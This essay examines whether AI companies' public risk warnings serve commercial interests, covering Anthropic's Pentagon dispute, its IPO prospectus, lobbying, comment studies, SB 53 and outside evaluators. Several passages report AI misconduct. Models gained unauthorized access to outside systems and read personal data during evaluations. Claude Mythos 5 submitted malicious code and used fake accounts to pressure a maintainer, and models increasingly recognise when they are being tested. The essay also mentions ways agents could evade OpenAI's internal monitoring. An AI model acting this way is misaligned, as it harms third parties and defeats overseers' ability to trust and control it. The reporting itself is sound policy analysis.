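This is strong evidence against the idea that the technology industry as a whole promotes fear of extinction, but weaker evidence against a narrower version of Ng's claim. Microsoft and Amazon already have customers, cash and famous names, so they need a dramatic story less and have more business for a regulator to disrupt. A young lab that sells only AI may gain more from persuading people that AI will change everything. The same pattern could also arise without any salesmanship, because people who think AI is the most important and dangerous technology in history are more likely to found a company devoted to it.

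Many warnings came before there was anything to sell. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that researchers without a corporate stake, including the two of them, were warning about such machines years before the labs existed. They told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish.

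The labs probably didn't invent the danger to sell chatbots, because the warnings began before the labs had any to sell. But warning of danger could still have brought other rewards. Altman proposed OpenAI to Musk three months after his blog post about the danger, and the lab's mission to protect humanity helped it recruit.

Altman's public warnings have softened since 2015, when he told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though great companies would come first. In his 2023 Senate testimony, he said the technology could go "quite wrong" but did not mention extinction. In November 2023 he said he did not think people would go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not discuss the subject.

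Amodei has shifted his emphasis between AI's benefits and its dangers. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how good the future could be, partly in response to his reputation as a pessimist. In January 2026, when Anthropic was far larger, he returned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describing the coming years as a "rite of passage" that would test humanity. By September he was calling for slower progress.

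Softer warnings are hard to interpret because they have several possible explanations. A cynical founder might stop warning once the company no longer needed attention and had begun to fear regulators. A founder who sincerely feared AI might say less under pressure from investors and lawyers. Altman might also have become less worried. But the softening counts against the claim that warnings of danger always help a company sell, since a company would have no commercial reason to drop a pitch that still worked.

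### The dispute with the US government

Speaking against the government's plans for AI can be expensive. But the most expensive case so far began with a contract, and much of it was about what Anthropic would let its customers do.

Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. The agreement barred the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

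The next day President Trump told federal agencies to "CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. The contractor ban threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue than the loss of its contract did, because military suppliers also buy software for unrelated work.

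Anthropic sued in two courts because the department relied on separate legal powers. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for the company. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Lin found officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government, and could not articulate any basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. Much of the evidence came from officials themselves. Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* quotes an earlier ruling, which noted that Trump and Hegseth had called the company "arrogant" and complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric".

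Lin's ruling protected what Anthropic had said but did not oblige the Pentagon to accept the company's terms. MeriTalk reported that the department could still lawfully choose another supplier. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the court also left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This ruling addressed a different legal basis, so it did not overturn Lin's, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the department had good grounds to see keeping Claude in its systems as a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear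 the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

The government's defenders say the dispute was never about criticism. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. He objected to a vital supplier wanting to keep control over lawful military uses. That is a reasonable ground for ending a contract, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for non-military work.

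Warnings about AI may have indirectly weakened Anthropic's legal position. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges at the appeal hearing suggested that the unpredictability of AI could itself justify the label. One called the technology "a fundamental black box". Clark had said much the same in the essay that angered Sacks, and Anthropic would struggle to argue in court that its product is fully predictable while publishing such essays.

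The dispute shows that Anthropic would give up a lot to keep two stated limits. It is weaker evidence about warnings of extinction, because extinction was not at issue. The refusal may also have earned the company admiration from customers and recruits, but Anthropic does not seem to have wanted a fight. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) describes Amodei meeting administration officials to mend relations less than three months before the refusal.

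### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

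A public warning can help a plaintiff because courts often ask whether a company knew, or should have known, that its conduct could cause harm. An executive who has written about a danger will struggle to argue later that it was unforeseeable. Lawyers therefore have reason to discourage executives from giving warnings. But avoiding warnings does not fully protect a company, since the nonprofits also sued Meta, whose chief executive had dismissed the danger.

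No court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims by early December. Judges would be deciding whether the companies broke California law, so even a victory for the nonprofits would not show that the leaders' forecasts were correct.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic had warned investors that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. The warning appeared in the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October 2026. A company must provide this document before it first sells shares to the public.

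Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. The most quoted sentence, printed in full in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is more guarded than the headlines suggested. In it, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers lacked adequate safeguards.

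According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that its positions on safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The company expected to keep speaking out anyway.

American law holds a company more strictly to what it says in a prospectus than to what it says in a speech. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the filing contained a false statement about something important, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They need not prove that the company intended to deceive them. The State of AI concludes that Anthropic once risked little by talking about danger, but that a prospectus makes such talk a legal representation.

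But the law punishes leaving out a risk far more than listing one that never materialises. If omitting a risk created a 1% chance (an invented figure) of a lawsuit costing a tenth of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic went on to raise, the expected cost would be about $81 million. Adding a paragraph to the filing costs almost nothing unless it frightens buyers, so companies list nearly everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that firms going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

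Amodei's earlier warnings had also left the company little choice but to mention existential risk in its prospectus. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the prospectus had ignored the subject, people could have asked why the company told investors less than Amodei had said on podcasts. The sentence about existential risk is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believed in October, because cautious lawyers would have included it whether the managers thought the chance was 20% or 1%.

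Anthropic toned down its warnings of danger in its prospectus compared with the speeches. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Anthropic attributed the fear to "concerns" that people had raised and gave no probability. If alarm were the best way to attract investors, we would expect Anthropic to have used it in the prospectus.

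Investors did hear a lot about the technology's power. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, without which the company expects to lose to its rivals. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for stricter AI safety, accused Anthropic of warning the public that self-improving AI might cause extinction while boasting to prospective investors that it was the company's "competitive advantage". This supports part of Ng's argument, because the same ability makes the technology frightening and the shares attractive, so a company can hardly warn about that ability without also promoting its shares.

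Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on 19 November, the first day of trading. The rise does not show that investors disbelieved the warning or were attracted by it. Extinction would make every other investment worthless too, so a buyer who took the risk seriously would have no financial reason to prefer a different share. The price can reflect fears of lawsuits, regulation or smaller accidents, but it is almost no guide to how investors judge the risk of extinction.

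### What a motive can explain

Marketing is a plausible explanation for broad statements about the immense power of future systems, which flatter the company that expects to build them. It is a weaker explanation for the prospectus's account of four Anthropic models that gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Mills reports that one used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, changed system settings and read an individual's personal information. Such details are unlikely to reassure customers. Securities law also gave Anthropic a reason to disclose the break-ins, since courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. The incidents could therefore be real even if the company is not especially candid.

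An executive can fear AI and also know that saying so helps the company. Amodei might sincerely fear a catastrophe, want laws to prevent one, and notice that those laws would suit Anthropic. The benefit to Anthropic does not disprove his fear, but even if he is sincere, his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe could be wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whether a warning is profitable has no bearing on how smart machines would behave. They want AI development stopped, so it helps their cause if readers set motives aside and consider the danger, but the argument holds no matter who makes it. Motives matter only in deciding how much weight to give an executive's word.

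## What reaches policymakers and how it affects them

A company's claims can distort policy once they reach the people who make or enforce it, whether through hearings, private meetings, written comments, advisory reports, the press or government tests. The company controls a different part of the evidence in each. At a hearing it chooses its answers but not the questions, and in a government test it often chooses which model to hand over.

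### Hearings and private meetings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Eight of the 21 witnesses were technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Leach classed two professors as partly industry. The executives' interests differed. Two of them ran companies that sell deepfake detection tools, so alarm about deepfakes helped their business. Stuart Russell, an academic at Berkeley, gave the most extravagant figure, estimating the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.

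Leach found that senators often dropped the qualifications in industry testimony. Altman said at the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses". If Blumenthal had Altman's testimony in mind, he turned a careful statement into an overstatement, even though no witness had overclaimed.

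Leach picked quotations to illustrate themes and did not count how often senators kept a qualification, so the study cannot show how often they dropped one. In 2026, AI solved previously unsolved mathematics problems, which contradicts Leach's view that AI models only copy their training material. The finding about dropped qualifications does not depend on that view.

Anyone can check what a witness said at a public hearing. Private meetings are harder to study, and the available figures measure the number of contacts, not their effects. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, a year in which the number of such lobbyists more than doubled. That finding comes from Public Citizen, which later sued the leading labs. In the same year, 77% of senior European Commission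 members' registered meetings on AI were with industry. "Industry" here includes companies that only use AI, and some that want stricter rules for their suppliers.

Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private, where no critic can point out the difference. Access to policymakers also varies. Research that Batzdorfer and Santagiustina cite found that large platform firms met European commissioners repeatedly, while smaller associations often met junior officials or got no meeting.

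### Written comments

American agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before making it final. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

The comments gave little support to the theory of information capture, in which companies gain control of regulators by submitting more technical material than officials can assess. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy.

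Citations are a rough measure of information, though. An engineer who describes from experience how a system fails may tell a regulator more than a lawyer who cites many sources. Businesses may also leave the formal argument to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did.

Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own research, but when they did, 64% of the citations were to preprints (papers that had not passed peer review), compared with 38% for universities. A regulator who relies on such a paper is relying on the company for both the claim and the evidence. The 64% is based on only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in AI research. They made up 42% of all the research that commenters cited.

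Very little research tests whether officials discount experts who have a stake in the answer. Tran and colleagues describe two indirectly relevant studies. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, which favours whoever holds the data. The other study examined 854 federal rules made between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. This suggests that officials don't simply do what such groups ask, but it doesn't show that they rejected the comments because of who sent them.

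### The press and the public

Companies can also influence officials indirectly, through what the public hears. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The most common patterns included presenting regulation as "red tape" or a threat to innovation.

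An argument that a rule would slow innovation can be both self-serving and correct, so the count measures how often such arguments and practices appeared in the news, not how much they distorted the law. It also depends on what journalists chose to cover.

Public discussion seems to come before official attention. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Schiff used time-series models to test whether the public's framing of AI predicted what federal policymakers later said. For AI in general, it did when the public was discussing the economy, but not when it was discussing ethics. Claims about jobs or growth may therefore be more likely to reach policymakers than claims about fairness. Timing alone cannot prove influence, because the public and officials could both be reacting to a product launch, with the public reacting first.

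### What experts say about regulatory capture

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, anyone alleging capture has to show both that the outcome is harmful and that industry influence caused it. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts to ask which channels of influence mattered most.

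| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
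| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

One form of agenda-setting, according to a former congressional staffer, is that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know far more about them, much as the military knows more about its own statistics than its critics do. Information overload came up in only one interview, which fits what Tran and colleagues later found in the comments.

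Most of the experts feared that industry would get rules that were too weak, or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which David Sacks later accused Anthropic of doing. One of them thought this was not yet a goal because AI developers weren't making money from their products, but that reason no longer applies to Anthropic, given its revenue. Most did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy.

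These counts reflect what informed people noticed, which may differ from what changed policy. A congressional staffer can easily see lobbying but may see no trace of a successful effort to keep a subject off the agenda. The interviewer also showed the experts a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which probably shaped their answers. Ten of the 17 interviews were with people in civil society, who compete with industry for officials' attention, and nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI took part.

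### Experiments on legislators and the public

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from other things happening at the same time. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2021 in which the researchers worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators, randomly varying the message. Some legislators received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others received neutral expert information with a fact sheet. Both kinds of message stressed either economic competition or ethics. A control group received only background on the think tank.

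*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* measured engagement, defined as clicking on a link or signing up for or attending a webinar. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. This small gap is not evidence that stories work better. Ethical and economic messages did equally well.

These are relative increases. If 5% of the control group had engaged (a hypothetical figure), a 34% increase would bring that to 6.7%, or about one more legislator in every 60. A click also indicates interest rather than belief, and an assistant may have clicked instead of the legislator. Because every email came from the same nonpartisan group, the experiment could not test whether legislators would have trusted a company less. It did show that a vivid story can win as much attention as a fact sheet, even on a technical subject, which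 helps anyone who has such a story, whether or not it is typical.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Critics say this suits technology companies. In three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 American and British participants in total, some read five news items about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

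The table gives the change in ratings, in points, among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
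| Impact of immediate harm if it occurred | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the results with an asterisk remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The warnings made people somewhat more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. The only sign that the warnings distracted people from immediate harm was the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

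These experiments measured opinions after a single short reading. People can worry about two things at once, but a legislature has limited hearing days and a limited budget, so warnings of extinction could crowd out other harms even if no voter became less concerned about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this objection and notes that the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention remains an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at political attention as well as public concern and found the claim of distraction largely unsupported, since attention to immediate problems had held steady or grown. However, that attention might have grown faster without the warnings.

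### The evidence dilemma

Governments also commission their own summaries of the science. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February. Over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts, but the writers had the final say. The senior advisers included both Geoffrey Hinton and Thomas Dietterich, the critic of the AI Impacts survey.

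The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks appears slowly. Governments that act early may adopt rules that do not work or do harm, and then find them hard to remove, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The report was itself an example of the problem it described. It covered evidence published before December 2025 and estimated that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. In May 2026, METR found that agents could complete tasks of about three hours with an 80% success rate. If "reliably" meant a similar rate, the figure had grown about sixfold within months of the report's publication.

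Officials would remain uncertain even if companies were completely candid, so dishonesty is not the main cause of the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and that tests before release are a poor guide to how it will behave afterwards.

AI companies limit the evidence available to policymakers by withholding information about what data they used, what went wrong in training and how their unreleased models perform. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as security and intellectual property. Outsiders can't easily fill the gap, because reproducing a leading model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that asks a government to wait for better evidence may therefore be asking for evidence that only it can provide. Officials could reasonably ask what the company will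 disclose, and by when.

### A law against misleading statements

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their safety frameworks, their published plans for handling such risks. The act exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

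Both conditions must hold, so an executive who sincerely believed something convenient but unreasonable could still put the company in breach by saying it. In principle, then, the law covers motivated reasoning as well as lying. It applies equally to exaggeration and reassurance. In practice, a wide range of statements could count as reasonable, because informed people put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 1% to 50%.

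The rule does not apply to labs that stay silent, to academics or campaigners, or to boasts about progress unless they also mislead people about catastrophic risk. It may also encourage the guarded wording that lawyers gave Anthropic's prospectus, since a vague statement is harder to prove false. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its September 2026 rate. A company might worry more about bad publicity or the documents a lawsuit could expose.

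In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. A court could decide that question without ruling on whether OpenAI misled anyone, so the case may not test the limits of the good-faith exception.

### Government testers and embedded evaluators

A government that tests models itself depends less on what companies say about them. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). British officials could learn of it directly from their own staff, without a company deciding how to present it.

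The test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off, so it does not show what ordinary customers would have encountered. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Bengio and colleagues had warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Officials also learn little about timelines from testing, and a government without legal power to demand a model sees only what the company agrees to provide.

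Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

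This kind of access can uncover things that a company has not noticed or has not mentioned. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) disclosed several ways an agent could evade the system. It also reported that, when the work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI has since said it monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

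Redactions can remove a lot of information, as they did from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if it lasts until after a vote or a product launch.

The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect because a bank examiner works for a regulator and has a legal right to be there, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. An evaluator who expects to need access next year has a reason to soften criticism this year, even if the company never asks for it. Evaluators who specialise in AI risk may also be inclined to emphasise that risk, since their work matters more if it is real.

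These remedies correct different failures. Penalties for false statements discourage companies from misleading people about danger, while compulsory publication of test results would make it harder to withhold unfavourable ones. Testers and embedded evaluators give officials evidence that the company had little or no part in selecting, and whistleblower protection helps when the company has hidden something even from those testers and evaluators. Wei and colleagues also recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for research, so that fewer of the people who advise officials depend on the industry. But companies sometimes help pay for technical staff in government, which would recreate that dependence.

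### Whether a decision can be traced to a revised claim

Nobody has measured how much distorted claims have changed AI policy. An estimate would have to compare what speakers believed, what they said, what officials concluded and what governments did. Existing studies each cover one step, and they measure it in meetings, citations, clicks or points on a scale, which cannot be combined. A useful next experiment would at least measure how much legislators discount claims from different speakers. Researchers would send legislators the same claim from a company, a university and a campaign group, with and without a note about the speaker's financial interest, and ask how likely they thought it was to be true.

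Tracing a single decision to one group's influence is also difficult. Tran and colleagues cite political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching a group's wishes does not prove that the group caused it. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act treated general-purpose models much as OpenAI had asked, but other companies and some governments wanted similar things, and OpenAI did not later disown the request.

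Several of the clearest reversals led to no identifiable decision. Altman dropped his 2023 proposal for a licensing agency, but Congress had never created one. Greg Brockman told a Senate hearing in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. Altman reminded senators of this in 2025 and said that OpenAI expected AGI before January 2029. The new forecast falls within the earlier range, or very close to its start, so it mostly replaced a vague claim with a bold one. The alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project is a better example of influence on policy. It helped win public money for American computing, and some researchers later said that colleagues had exaggerated it. But the Pentagon also had military reasons to fund AI.

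Safety frameworks are the best recent candidate for a case in which AI companies' public statements shaped policy. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in 2023, and other labs adopted similar documents. One expert told Wei and colleagues that such voluntary commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 then required large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. In February 2026, a month after the act took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

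The act allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law that holds companies to their own commitments therefore protects the public less when a company weakens those commitments. California's legislators might have passed the same law even if Anthropic had never made the promise.
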